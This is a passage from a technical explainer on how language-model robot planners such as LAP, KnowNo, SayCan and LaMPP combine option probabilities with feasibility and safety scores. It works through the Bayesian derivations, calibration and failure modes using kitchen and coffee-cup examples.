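Only the prompt score rejects the metal bowl, and only the context score rules out the glass bowl completely. The plastic bowl gets 0.85 rather than 0.99 because some plastics soften in a microwave and the list doesn't include the type. Mullen and Manocha got their best results in the kitchen by multiplying the two scores. They give much the same explanation, that the context score removes invented objects and places while the prompt score accounts for safety.

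However, the metal bowl is a weak test of world knowledge because it appears in a worked example in Mullen and Manocha's prompt. In that example, the scene contains a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave, the proposed action is to put the metal bowl in the microwave, and the answer is "False". A model could copy that answer without knowing anything about metal. Other hazards in the kitchen tasks, such as a request to place the bowl on the stove, are better evidence. Mullen and Manocha noticed an improvement on safety-related tasks, but they describe it as a qualitative impression and give no separate figure.

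Because the question is ordinary text, a developer can change the requirement without training anything. Mullen and Manocha give the example of a robot that must stay within a certain area. The question might become "Is this possible and safe without leaving the kitchen?", and "take the cup to the bedroom" should then score low. A developer could also ask whether an object weighs less than the arm can lift, or whether an action is safe with a small child in the room.

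A prompt that adds a requirement also needs to include the facts for judging whether an action meets it. LAP's prompt lists the objects on the counter but doesn't give their weights or their positions on it. If the cup is in the bedroom and the prompt doesn't mention this, the model can only guess whether fetching it would violate the requirement. The model also can't tell whether a cup is behind a row of wine glasses, because the list is the same wherever the glasses stand. The worked examples need revising too, because they may contradict the new question.

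*AdaPlanBench*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests planning under constraints from both the world and the user. The best of ten leading models reached 67.75% accuracy. Performance fell as constraints accumulated, user constraints were especially hard, and many failures came from a weak grasp of the physical situation. The models had to adapt whole plans as constraints emerged, which is harder than judging a single action, so the accuracy figure does not give the error rate of a prompt score.

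Asking separately whether an action is possible and whether it is safe might work better than combining the two in one question. A score of 0.5 for "possible and safe" could reflect uncertainty about whether the robot can lift the pan or about whether the pan is cool. With separate questions, the software could multiply the probability that the action is possible by the probability that it is safe if it is possible. This requires an extra call, but it also shows what the robot needs to ask.

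The prompt score inherits mistakes from the perceived list and from the language model's knowledge. If the list includes a kettle that isn't there, the kettle will usually pass as something the robot can pick up. If the same model writes the options and judges them, a factual error that led to a bad option may also lead the model to approve it. A different judge model might make different mistakes. Mullen and Manocha tried the older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge to save money, and help rates rose by less than 4% on average.

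None of these scores works for KnowNo's last option, "an option not listed here". It names no object, so the context formula gives it 1 by default and the perception formula divides by zero. A language model can't judge whether an unspecified action is safe. Someone has to choose a value by hand, and that value affects how readily the robot asks for help.

### How far to trust a judgement of feasibility

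The probability of "True" has the same weaknesses as the letter probabilities, and a developer who can't access it may ask the model for a percentage instead. *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on the related question of whether the action a robot had just tried had succeeded.

The researchers collected 142 samples of a robot arm at work, 72 successes and 70 failures. The arm put a computer mouse on a notebook, placed a sponge or a phone on or in a drawer, and opened and closed the drawer. LLaVA received an image and a description of the step. With one prompt, it answered directly whether the scene was now as expected. With another, it described how the objects were arranged before answering. With a further prompt, it chose the next step of the plan, and any choice other than the planned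 one counted as a report of failure.

Zheng and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer token, by entropy (how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens), and by having the model complete the sentence "I am X% certain that the answer is Y". To test each measure, they gradually discarded the least confident answers and plotted the accuracy of the rest. The area under this curve is roughly the average accuracy over all stages of discarding.

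| Prompt | Correct answers | Area, token probability | Area, entropy | Usable percentages | Area, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 46.2% | 0.44 |
| Describe first | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 68.9% | 0.50 |
| Choose next step | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 58.5% | 0.04 |

If confidence carried no information, discarding answers based on it would leave accuracy unchanged, and the area would roughly equal the share of correct answers. With the direct question, token probability gave an area of 0.65 against an accuracy of 57.5%, so it helped a little. This gain almost disappeared when the model described the scene first. Stated percentages did worse than uninformative confidence would. When the model gave one after the direct question, 57.1% of its answers were correct but the area was only 0.44, which suggests that it was often more confident in its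 wrong answers than in its right ones. It gave no usable percentage for more than half of the questions asked this way.

These results favour reading the probability of "True" over asking for a number, but they come from a weak judge. Failures and successes are about equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time. None of the three accuracies is possible with 142 answers, but all three are possible with 106, so the results may leave out some of the data.

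In tests on a real robot arm, Zheng and colleagues had LLaVA ask a person whenever its entropy exceeded 0.6. Success on three tasks rose from 30%, 50% and 10% to 70%, 80% and 70%, and a person stepped in for 22% to 32% of the checks. Handing checks to a person can't explain the whole gain. On the drawer task, a person took over 21.8% of the checks, and accuracy on the checks LLaVA handled itself rose from 25.8% to 76%. Even if LLaVA would have got every one of the referred checks wrong, removing them would have raised accuracy only to 33%, so the runs must also have differed in other ways, such as in how often the drawer really opened.

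This study is now out of date because models have become much better at interpreting images. It also tested only whether confident answers were right more often than doubtful ones, which is not the same as calibration.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* that language models are often too confident when they judge a plan before anyone has tried it. They distinguish the planner's judgement of a plan $\pi$ from limited information, $J(\pi \mid \mathcal{I})$, from whether the plan could work given all the facts, $E(\pi \mid \phi)$. When the two differ, every step may run without an error message and still achieve nothing. For example, a robot might open a drawer correctly and find no cup in it.

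Their tests involve no robots. Language models answer questions from six benchmarks, in most cases with the help of tools such as web search. Three agents share the work: a planner that remembers the plans that failed, a diagnoser that remembers those that worked, and an executor that remembers everything. The planner proposes nine plans for the next step. Each agent rates every plan from 1 to 5 for feasibility and also predicts the ratings of the other two. If $e_i(k)$ is agent $i$'s own rating of plan $k$, and $\bar{e}_{-i}(k)$ is the average rating it predicts for the others, the system picks the plan with the highest average over the agents of

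$$\log e_i(k) - \log \bar{e}_{-i}(k)$$

When this differs from the planner's own favourite, the diagnoser writes a warning into the planner's memory for later rounds.

The full system answered 46.3% of questions correctly on average, compared with 36.5% for a version that went ahead with its plan and 41.6% for one that could return to an earlier step and replan. With two other language models, the full system scored about 11 percentage points higher than the version that went straight ahead. This is reasonable evidence that acting on the planner's first judgement of feasibility reduces accuracy.

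It is less clear what corrected the judgement. On the four benchmarks where Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system, average accuracy was 36.9% with neither the selection rule nor the warnings, 35.7% with the selection rule alone, and 46.5% with both. So comparing ratings helped only when the system also kept warnings from earlier disagreements. The selection formula also doesn't quite match Wang and colleagues' description of it as favouring plans whose ratings are stable from agent to agent. It rewards plans that agents rate higher than they expect the others to. If all three agents rate a plan 5, it scores log 5 − log 5 = 0 when they expect the others to rate it 5, but log 5 − log 2, or about 0.92, when they expect the others to rate it 2.

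Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of final answers but not calibration error, so their results don't show how often a plan rated 4 out of 5 was feasible. To find this out for a robot, a developer would need people to label options as feasible or not in a range of scenes, and would then compare the labels with the prompt scores. The developer would also need to count unsafe options separately, because if 5% of options are unsafe, a judge that gives every option 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but still lets the robot put the metal bowl in the microwave every time.

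## Combining prior and evidence into a posterior

LAP multiplies the letter probability of each option by its feasibility score. With $p^*(y^i)$ for the letter probability of option $y^i$ and $a^i$ for its score, Mullen and Manocha write

$$p(y^i) = p^*(y^i) \cdot a^i$$

and call the result the final probability that the option is the user's intent. They don't derive this formula. Its results sum to less than 1 whenever an option with a non-zero prior scores below 1, so they can't yet be the probabilities of competing options. Bayes' theorem gives a reason for multiplying and adds a step that makes the results sum to 1.

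### Deriving the product

Let $y$ be the hypothesis that the user wants a particular option, and $x$ the instruction. The scene evidence $s$ is what the robot's perception has found, and the world-knowledge evidence $w$ is a language model's judgement of what is possible and safe. The robot needs the probability of $y$ given all three. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid x, s, w) = \frac{p(y, s, w \mid x)}{p(s, w \mid x)}$$

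The chain rule splits the numerator into three factors, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. The denominator doesn't contain $y$, so it is the same for every option. The posterior is therefore proportional to the numerator:

$$p(y \mid x, s, w) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(s \mid y, x)\; p(w \mid y, s, x)$$

This factorization holds for any probabilities. The first factor is the prior, the chance that someone who asks for "my coffee cup" wants this option, before the robot considers the room. The second is the chance that perception would report a cup, a mug, a cat, a table and a couch if the user wanted this option. This chance should be low for "pick up the coffee cup", because people seldom ask for a coffee cup in a room without one. The third is the chance that the language model would give the judgements it gave if the user wanted this option in this scene.

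Nobody has good figures for the second and third factors, which would take a large record of rooms and requests. LAP's scores answer the easier question of whether an option is possible and safe here. Two simplifications put them in place of the likelihoods. The first is to assume that, once it is settled what the user wants, the scene evidence doesn't depend on the wording of the instruction, and the world-knowledge evidence depends on neither the wording nor the scene evidence. The factors then shrink to $p(s \mid y)$ and $p(w \mid y)$. The second is to assume that each of these is proportional to a score:

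$$p(s \mid y) = c_s\, a_s(y), \qquad p(w \mid y) = c_w\, a_w(y)$$

Here $a_s$ is a scene-grounding score, $a_w$ is a world-knowledge score, and the constants $c_s$ and $c_w$ are the same for every option. To get the posterior, one divides each option's product by the sum over all options $y'$. The constants occur in every term and cancel:

$$p(y \mid x, s, w) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, a_s(y)\, a_w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, a_s(y')\, a_w(y')}$$

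The numerator is LAP's product with two scores, and the division is the step that LAP leaves out.

Normalization cancels any factor common to all the scores, so only the ratios between scores affect the posterior. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same posterior as 0.45 and 0.05, so a judge that is too strict by the same factor for every option doesn't change the result. Without normalization, halving every score would halve every result, which might change the behavior of a robot that compares the results with a fixed threshold.

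There is also a shorter derivation of the product. Suppose the robot assumes that the user has asked for something it can safely do, and treats this as its only evidence. If the user wants the mug, the probability of that evidence is the probability that picking up the mug is feasible. A feasibility score that accurately estimates this probability is therefore the likelihood itself, with no constant to cancel. However, this derivation treats an assumption about the user as an observation.

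### The coffee cup in numbers

Mullen and Manocha illustrate their method with a figure in which a user asks the robot to get a coffee cup from the living room. The figure gives a prior and a feasibility score for each of four options, and leaves out the "option not listed here" that KnowNo adds. The numbers are examples, not measurements. The joint scores and posteriors follow from them.

| Option | Prior | Feasibility score | Joint score | Posterior |
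|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the mug | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.59 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.15 |
| pick up the cup | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.17 |
| pick up the coffee cup | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.530 | 1 |

The mug's posterior is 0.315 / 0.53, or about 0.59. The coffee cup, which had the highest prior, has the lowest posterior. The four posteriors add up to 0.99 because of rounding.

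For any two options, the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their scores. For the mug and the coffee cup this is (0.35 / 0.45) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 7, so the mug is now seven times as probable as the coffee cup. For the mug and the cup, the ratio stays at 3.5 × 1 = 3.5. Both objects are in the room and have the same score, so the robot's preference for the mug over the cup comes entirely from the letter probabilities.

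The mug overtakes the coffee cup once the coffee cup's score falls below 0.315 / 0.45 = 0.7, so a rough score is enough to establish the new ranking. The mug's posterior is more sensitive to that score. It is 0.65 if the coffee cup scores 0, the value given by the context score, and 0.50 if the coffee cup scores 0.31, the probability calculated earlier that an unlisted coffee cup is present.

The result is also fragile because two options may describe the same action. Suppose "coffee cup" is just the user's name for the cup on the list. The priors of the two options should then be added, giving 0.55. With the cup's score of 0.9, the joint score is 0.495, against 0.315 for the mug and 0.08 for the table. The posteriors become 0.56 for the cup, 0.35 for the mug and 0.09 for the table, and the robot's best guess is now the cup. Multiplication alone can't find this answer, because it moves probability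 from "pick up the coffee cup" to the other options in proportion to their joint scores, regardless of which one is closest to what the user said.

### Adding a second score

The microwave example from the previous section, which has a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and an invented glass bowl, needs both kinds of evidence. Like the scores, the priors used here are made up: 0.45 for metal, 0.35 for plastic and 0.20 for glass.

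| Option | Prior | Context score | Prompt score | Joint score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metal bowl | 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.07 |
| plastic bowl | 0.35 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.2975 | 0.93 |
| glass bowl | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

One can also add the evidence in steps. After the context score alone, the metal and plastic bowls have posteriors of 0.5625 and 0.4375, which become the priors for the second step. Multiplying them by 0.05 and 0.85 gives about 0.028 and 0.372, and dividing by their sum of 0.40 gives 0.07 and 0.93 again. The order of the steps doesn't change the result either.

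The two calculations agree as a matter of arithmetic, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores carry separate information. The prompt score comes from a question that includes the list of objects, so the glass bowl's 0.30 may already reflect its absence from the list. The full derivation prevents this double counting by conditioning the third factor on the scene, but the plain product drops that condition.

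### Starting from the scene instead

The derivation above begins with the instruction and treats the scene as evidence. *BayesianVLA* (2026) does the reverse for a vision-language-action model. For an action $a$, an image $v$ and an instruction $x$, its rule for the best policy amounts to a prior multiplied by a ratio:

$$p(a \mid v, x) = p(a \mid v) \times \frac{p(x \mid a, v)}{p(x \mid v)}$$

The prior $p(a \mid v)$ is how likely each action is in this scene before the robot hears any instruction. The likelihood $p(x \mid a, v)$ is how probable the instruction is given the action and the scene. If all the factors came from one consistent set of probabilities, both routes would lead to the same posterior, since each factors the same joint probability of action, scene and instruction. In practice, different models supply the factors, so the choice of route affects the posterior.

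In the living-room example, the options are actions the robot could take with the objects it sees, so "pick up the coffee cup" is not among them. Suppose the prior is 0.45 each for the mug and the cup and 0.10 for going to the table. The likelihood is how probable it is that a user who wanted each action would say "my coffee cup". If the likelihoods are 0.2 for the mug, 0.3 for the cup and 0.01 for the table, multiplying by the priors gives 0.09, 0.135 and 0.001, and normalizing gives posteriors of about 0.40, 0.60 and 0.004. These numbers are also invented. The advantage of this structure is that the user's phrase counts as evidence about real objects, and no probability is assigned to an object that isn't there. A language model could supply the likelihoods by scoring the user's sentence once for each action.

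Starting from the scene also has a weakness, which *BayesianVLA* traces to how people collect robot data. An operator typically repeats one task many times in a fixed scene. If every picture of a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, a model can predict the instruction from the picture, so $p(x \mid v)$ is close to 1. For the recorded action, $p(x \mid a, v)$ is also close to 1. Their ratio is then about 1, so the posterior is nearly the same as the prior and the instruction has almost no effect. A robot trained on such data could open the cabinet whatever its user asked for. The coffee cup example shows the opposite failure, in which a text-based planner follows the user's words and neglects the room.

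### SayCan and LaMPP

Google's SayCan, from 2022, multiplied a language score by a measure of feasibility before LAP did. It gives the robot a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model supplies the probability of each description as the next step towards carrying out the instruction. A trained value function supplies the other factor, which Mullen and Manocha call an affordance value and which indicates how much the action is worth in the robot's present surroundings. The robot performs the skill with the highest product.

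A value function predicts a robot's future reward. If the reward is 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, the expected reward equals the probability of success. With this reward, SayCan's product is the probability that a skill is the right next step times the probability that it would work. The result is the probability that both are true, like the earlier product of "wanted", "feasible" and "successful", and it needs no rescaling.

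The two readings of the product can give very different numbers. Suppose one skill has a language score of 0.6 and an affordance value of 0.5, and the only other skill has 0.4 and 0.25. The products are 0.30 and 0.10. Normalizing them as joint scores in Bayes' theorem gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. SayCan uses only the ranking of the skills, so it would choose the same skill under either reading. But a robot that uses the number to decide whether to ask for help might ask at 0.30 and act at 0.75.

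Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LaMPP*, did start from Bayes' theorem, using a language model for the prior and a perception model for the likelihood. They first applied this to labeling objects in photographs of rooms. Their image model, RedNet, almost always mistook shower curtains for ordinary curtains. A language model can correct this because texts about bathrooms often mention shower curtains. For each room and object, they prompted GPT-3 to judge whether it was plausible for the room to contain the object. They then took the relative probability of the answer "plausible" and rescaled it over all the object labels to get the prior. LAP's prompt score comes from a very similar question, but LAP uses the answer as evidence.

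RedNet returns the probability of a label given the picture, whereas Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the picture given the label. Li and colleagues convert one into the other by dividing by the label's own prior:

$$p(x_i \mid d_i) \propto \frac{p_{\text{seg}}(d_i \mid x_i)}{p(d_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a segment of the picture, $d_i$ is a label, and $p_{\text{seg}}$ is RedNet's output. To see why the division matters, suppose there are only two labels and ordinary curtains outnumber shower curtains 19 to 1 in the training pictures.

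| Label | RedNet's output | Share in training | Output ÷ share | Prior in a bathroom | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curtain | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| shower curtain | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.93 |

An output of 0.15 is three times what one would expect from the training share alone, so the picture is evidence for a shower curtain even though RedNet's output for "curtain" is higher. Multiplying the raw outputs by the bathroom prior would give 0.17 for the curtain and 0.12 for the shower curtain, so the label would still be wrong. The actual model is more elaborate, since it sums over the rooms that the picture might show and allows for objects that look alike.

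LAP's perception score is also a probability of an object given a picture, but LAP multiplies it in without dividing by anything. There is some precedent for this in LaMPP's second task, where a robot searches a home for an object such as a television. Li and colleagues normalise the navigation program's confidence that the object is present and treat the result directly as the likelihood.

On the labelling task, the improvement was narrow. The overlap between predicted and true outlines, averaged over 37 kinds of object, rose from 47.8 to 48.3. The score for shower curtains rose by 18.9 points, which adds about half a point to the average and so accounts for roughly the whole gain. Li and colleagues then retrained RedNet without any picture that showed a bed and a nightstand together. The retrained RedNet never predicted a nightstand in the test pictures. Adding the language model's prior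 raised the nightstand score by 8.9 points, but the average rose only from 33.8 to 34.0. A prior from text seems to help most where the perception model has a specific blind spot.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also tried giving RedNet's labels to GPT-3 as text and letting it choose the true ones, instead of combining probabilities. This helped with shower curtains too, by 16.9 points, but the average fell to 37.5 and the score for toilets fell by 37.2. This comparison bears more directly on robot planners because KnowNo's prompt also passes on perception as text, without the perception model's uncertainty. GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards and labelling pictures is not planning, so the size of the loss doesn't predict how much a current planner would lose. The result still supports keeping perception as a separate factor with its own probability.

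### From LAP to LBAP

Like SayCan, LAP multiplies two factors, but it obtains them differently. It uses the probabilities of option letters instead of whole action descriptions, and a feasibility score instead of trained value functions, which Mullen and Manocha considered extremely difficult to train for every action a home robot might need. The feasibility score measures whether an action is possible and safe in the scene, while SayCan's value functions estimate whether the particular robot would succeed, given its grip and reach. Picking up a cup that the robot tends to drop can therefore still score 0.9 in LAP.

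The 2024 version of LAP treats the feasibility score as its main discovery and doesn't mention Bayes' theorem. Mullen and Manocha released a revised version, renamed LBAP, in June 2025, and it appeared at the robotics conference IROS that October. The new abstract no longer mentions the feasibility score. Its key finding is that Bayesian inference can calibrate a robot's confidence more accurately by accounting for scene grounding and world knowledge. Scene grounding fits the context and perception scores in the older feasibility score, and world knowledge fits the prompt score.

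Both abstracts give the same main result, a cut of over 33% in the help rate at a 70% success rate on a real robot. Mullen (2025) repeats this result for LBAP in *Enabling Safe Robotic Companions Through Human-Aware Simulation, Natural Communication, and Emergency Response*, the summary of his doctoral thesis. The figure would likely stay the same if the revision mainly gave the existing calculation a new justification, although a changed calculation could also have produced a similar figure.

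A developer can use the product from LAP's 2024 formula as a score and just check whether it leads to fewer questions. To call the result a posterior, the developer must also rescale it over a complete list of options and show that each score behaves like a likelihood. A judge's answer to "Is this possible and safe?" may not behave that way.

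## What must hold for the posterior to be a probability of success

In the coffee-cup example, the mug's posterior of 0.59 is a probability of success if robots that act on a posterior of 0.59 succeed 59% of the time. This follows from the mathematics only under six assumptions, each of which will sometimes fail for a home robot.

### Exactly one right option on the list

Dividing by the sum of the joint scores assumes that exactly one option is right. The posterior therefore understates an action's probability of success when several actions would satisfy the user, as in KnowNo's example of a request for something to drink. Suppose a user asks for a cola, and the planner assigns a posterior of 0.48 each to the Coke and the Pepsi on the counter and 0.04 to everything else. Fetching the Coke would satisfy the user about 96% of the time, but a robot that acts only when the posterior is above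 0.8 would ask a needless question.

One repair is to make the user's goal the hypothesis instead of the action. Suppose that 20% of people who say this want a Coke in particular, 10% want a Pepsi in particular, and 70% want any cola. The chance that action $y$ satisfies the user is the total probability of the goals $g$ that it meets:

$$P(y \text{ satisfies the user}) = \sum_{g \,:\, y \text{ meets } g} P(g \mid x)$$

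This gives 0.9 for the Coke and 0.8 for the Pepsi. Rescaling these to sum to 1 would be wrong, because both drinks can satisfy the same person, so the total of 1.7 is correct. The drawback is that something, probably a language model, has to list the goals and judge which actions meet each one.

Ren and colleagues deal with the same problem when they set KnowNo's threshold. If a labelled example has several acceptable options, they count the one with the highest confidence as correct. This makes the threshold work for such tasks, but the confidence in the Coke is still about one half.

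The list may also contain no acceptable option. Say that all four of the planner's options name objects that aren't in the room. Their priors are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, with 0.05 for "an option not listed here", and their feasibility scores are 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The best joint score is only 0.02, but rescaling can make it look respectable:

| Treatment of "an option not listed here" | Posterior of the best listed option | Posterior of "not listed" |
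|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.65 | none |
| Feasibility score of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Feasibility score of 1 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Labelled tasks can guide the choice of a score for "not listed". Among tasks where the planner failed to list what the user wanted, the score should be the share in which the user wanted something feasible. The sum of the joint scores before rescaling is also worth keeping. Here the four listed options add up to 0.031, compared with 0.53 in the coffee-cup example, and a total that low means the list is probably wrong.

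### Evidence counted twice

Bayes' theorem assumes that the prior doesn't already reflect the evidence. Suppose two options have priors of 0.5 each, and the list of objects has a likelihood of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the posterior of the favoured option is 0.75. If the software applies the same list again, the products are 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the posterior rises to 0.90 even though the robot has no new information.

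In LAP, the same list can affect the posterior three times, through the letter probabilities, the context score and the prompt score. In this example, each use at full strength multiplies the odds by 3, so the odds are 3 after one use, 9 after two and 27 after three, which gives a posterior of 0.96.

The real error is probably smaller, because language models make only partial use of the list. Suppose the letter probabilities reflect half of the list's weight in log-odds. The prior odds are then √3, or about 1.7, instead of 1. A full-strength score raises them to 5.2, giving a posterior of 0.84, which is still well above the correct 0.75.

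A developer could avoid the problem by removing the list of objects from the prompt that asks for a letter. The model's answer would then depend only on what people usually mean by such an instruction, but the model might lose information it needs to understand the instruction, such as how many drawers there are. The developer could instead keep the prompt and weaken the score by raising it to a power $w$ between 0 and 1. The score has no effect when $w = 0$ and counts as entirely new information when $w = 1$. In the half-counted case, $w = 0.5$ brings the posterior back to 0.75. Nobody knows how much of the list the model has used, so the developer has to estimate $w$ from data.

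### One model for two jobs

Multiplying two scores also assumes that the scene evidence and the world-knowledge evidence are independent once the wanted option is fixed. A perception error that affects both, such as the invented kettle, breaks this assumption.

A related danger is that the same error can be counted twice when one language model supplies both the prior and the world-knowledge score. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that glass bowls shatter in microwaves. Asked to heat some soup in either a glass or a plastic bowl, it gives the glass bowl a prior of 0.3, where a model without this error would have given 0.5. Asked whether each action is possible and safe, it scores glass 0.3 and plastic 0.9, again because of the error. The joint scores are 0.09 for glass and 0.63 for plastic. After normalization, the error has raised the plastic bowl's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 in the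 prior, and then to 0.88 in the posterior.

Shared errors also weaken the score as a safety check. If the planner favours an unsafe option in 10% of tasks and an independent judge approves unsafe options 10% of the time, both fail in 1% of tasks. If the judge is the same model and approves half the unsafe options it favoured as a planner, both fail in 5%.

Using a different model as the judge may help, though models trained on much the same text may make the same errors about glass. Mullen and Manocha tried an older model as the judge but didn't measure whether the two models made the same mistakes. In LaMPP, Li and colleagues separate the sources more fully, since their perception model can be wrong about a curtain, but not because of text it was trained on.

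Other Bayesian systems built on language models face the same difficulty. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, have a language model list factors that bear on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a charging station at a given place. They assume that the factors are conditionally independent. If factor $j$ on its own gives the answer "yes" a probability of $p_j$, the $N$ factors together give approximately

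$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\prod_{j=1}^{N} p_j}{\prod_{j=1}^{N} p_j + \prod_{j=1}^{N} (1 - p_j)}$$

Three factors at 0.75 each give 0.96. But if all three restate one fact, as "busy road", "heavy traffic" and "many cars" do, the answer should still be 0.75. The general formula behind this one weights each factor, and weights of one third would restore 0.75. Feng and colleagues set every weight to 1 because they had no prior information that favoured another choice.

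Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, prevents guesses from supporting each other. The system stores observed facts and model predictions separately. It uses the predictions only to discard unpromising plans, and bases each new prediction on observed facts alone. Before the robot commits to a plan, a checking program must confirm the plan's preconditions from observed facts. If $Q$ is the set of facts that the robot went and checked, and each check of a fact $q$ is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon(q)$, then

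$$P(\text{plan is feasible}) \geq 1 - \sum_{q \in Q} \varepsilon(q)$$

If a plan has three checks that each fail at most 2% of the time, the probability that it is feasible is therefore at least 94%. The robot may need to make extra observations, such as opening a cupboard to look inside where LAP would have queried a model. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Qu reports success rates competitive with those of strong language-model agents, with fewer rounds of replanning. The bound assumes that the robot's first observation is correct and covers only feasibility, so a plan can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted.

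### What a feasibility score is evidence of

Nobody has figures for the true likelihoods. Judea Pearl described a way around this kind of problem, called virtual evidence, in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Suppose someone hears a faint sound that may be a burglar alarm. The listener can't know the probability of hearing precisely that sound, but may judge it four times as probable if the alarm is ringing as if it isn't. That ratio is enough to update the prior, because normalizing cancels any factor common to both likelihoods. With a prior of 0.1 for the alarm, the posterior is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.31.

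LAP's scores can be used as likelihoods in Bayes' theorem in the same way, but scores of 0.9 for the mug and 0.1 for the coffee cup would then mean that the robot's evidence is nine times as probable when the user wants the mug as when they want the coffee cup. Asking "Is this possible and safe?" doesn't establish that ratio. The answer estimates p(feasible | option, scene), the chance that an action would work in this room, whereas the likelihood is p(scene | option), the chance of finding the room like this when someone wants that action.

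The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a user says "put the plate away" about a plate with sauce on it. The robot could safely put it in the cupboard or the dishwasher, so both options score about 1 and the posterior is about equal to the prior. Yet a dirty plate is far more common when people mean the dishwasher, so the sauce is strong evidence for the dishwasher, which the feasibility score doesn't reflect. The score can also favour the wrong action, because people often ask for help with difficult things. Someone who hands the robot a jar and says "help me with this" probably wants it opened, but a feasibility score would favour the easier task of putting it on the shelf.

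One way to get real likelihoods is to treat the score itself as the observation and count how often right and wrong options receive it. A developer would take a few hundred tasks with known answers and sort the options by score. With invented numbers:

| Feasibility score | Share of right options | Share of wrong options | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5% | 40% | 0.125 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 |
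| 0.8 and above | 80% | 40% | 2 |

The developer then multiplies each option's prior by the ratio for its score and rescales the results as before. In the coffee-cup example, the mug, the cup and the table all fall in the top band and the coffee cup in the bottom one. The mug gets 0.61 and the coffee cup 0.05, close to the 0.59 and 0.08 that the raw scores gave. With a poor judge, the two methods would give very different results. If 5% of wrong options scored low and 75% scored high, the ratios for those bands would be 1 and 1.07, and the coffee cup would still be more probable than the mug. The raw scores would be the same with either judge, so the developer can't tell from them whether the judge is good.

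This method assumes that the scores of different options on one list are independent once the right option is known. It also assumes that the shares are the same for every kind of task, which is doubtful if the judge is more accurate on kitchen tasks than on workshop tasks.

### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

An option with a score of 0 keeps a posterior of 0 whatever evidence comes later, just as it would with a prior of 0. Suppose the context score for the coffee cup is 0 because the list doesn't mention it. The user then says, "No, my coffee cup, the one in the dishwasher." Even if that sentence is 99 times as likely if the user means the coffee cup as it is if they mean any other option, the coffee cup's posterior is still 0. If the coffee cup had scored 0.02 and the other three options 1, its posterior would have been 0.016 before the correction and 0.62 after it.

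Multiplying by a score of 1 changes nothing, so a score of 1 is a problem only when every other option scores 0. Suppose a user asks for a coffee cup in a room where the software has recognised only a vase, and the planner lists "pick up the vase" with a prior of 0.05. If the calculation omits "an option not listed here", picking up the vase is the only option that passes the context check, so its posterior is exactly 1.

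The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such values Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. For the context score, a sensible floor is roughly the rate at which the check rejects correct options. If it rejects 2% of them, 0.02 is a reasonable replacement for 0.

A score of 0 is warranted when an option calls a motion command that the robot's software doesn't contain, because the robot can't carry it out and no later observation will change that. A developer may also want to forbid an action outright, such as putting metal in a microwave. A separate rule is better for this than a score of 0, because it blocks the action without changing the estimate of what the user wants.

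### Wanted and feasible

If a feasibility score is the probability that the robot could carry out an option, given that the user wants it, then the joint score is the probability that the option is both wanted and feasible. For the mug, this is 0.315. The four joint scores add up to 0.53, which is the probability that the user has asked for something the robot can do. The other 0.47 is the probability that the user wants something impossible or unsafe, and 0.405 of it comes from the missing coffee cup.

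Dividing by 0.53 discards those cases. The mug's rise from 0.315 to 0.59 therefore comes from assuming that the request is feasible, in addition to anything the robot has learned about the mug. That assumption is fair when the user knows the room, but a user may not know that someone has taken the coffee cup to work. KnowNo's kitchen tasks also deliberately include unsafe requests.

Rescaling can give the wrong result when an instruction is clear but unsafe. Suppose a user says "put the metal bowl in the microwave", and the planner gives the metal bowl a prior of 0.97 and the plastic bowl 0.03. With prompt scores of 0.02 and 0.85, the joint scores are 0.019 and 0.026. Rescaling gives the plastic bowl a posterior of 0.57, which implies that the user probably meant that bowl, even though they meant the metal one. The joint scores add up to only 0.045, which indicates that the robot shouldn't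 carry out the request. It would do better to explain the danger than to heat a different bowl.

A compromise is to estimate how often users know what is possible. Suppose 80% of requests come from people who ask only for feasible things, and the other 20% from people who ask regardless of feasibility. The chance that the mug is both wanted and feasible is then 0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.315, or about 0.54. A robot could estimate the 80% from a record of which past requests turned out to be impossible.

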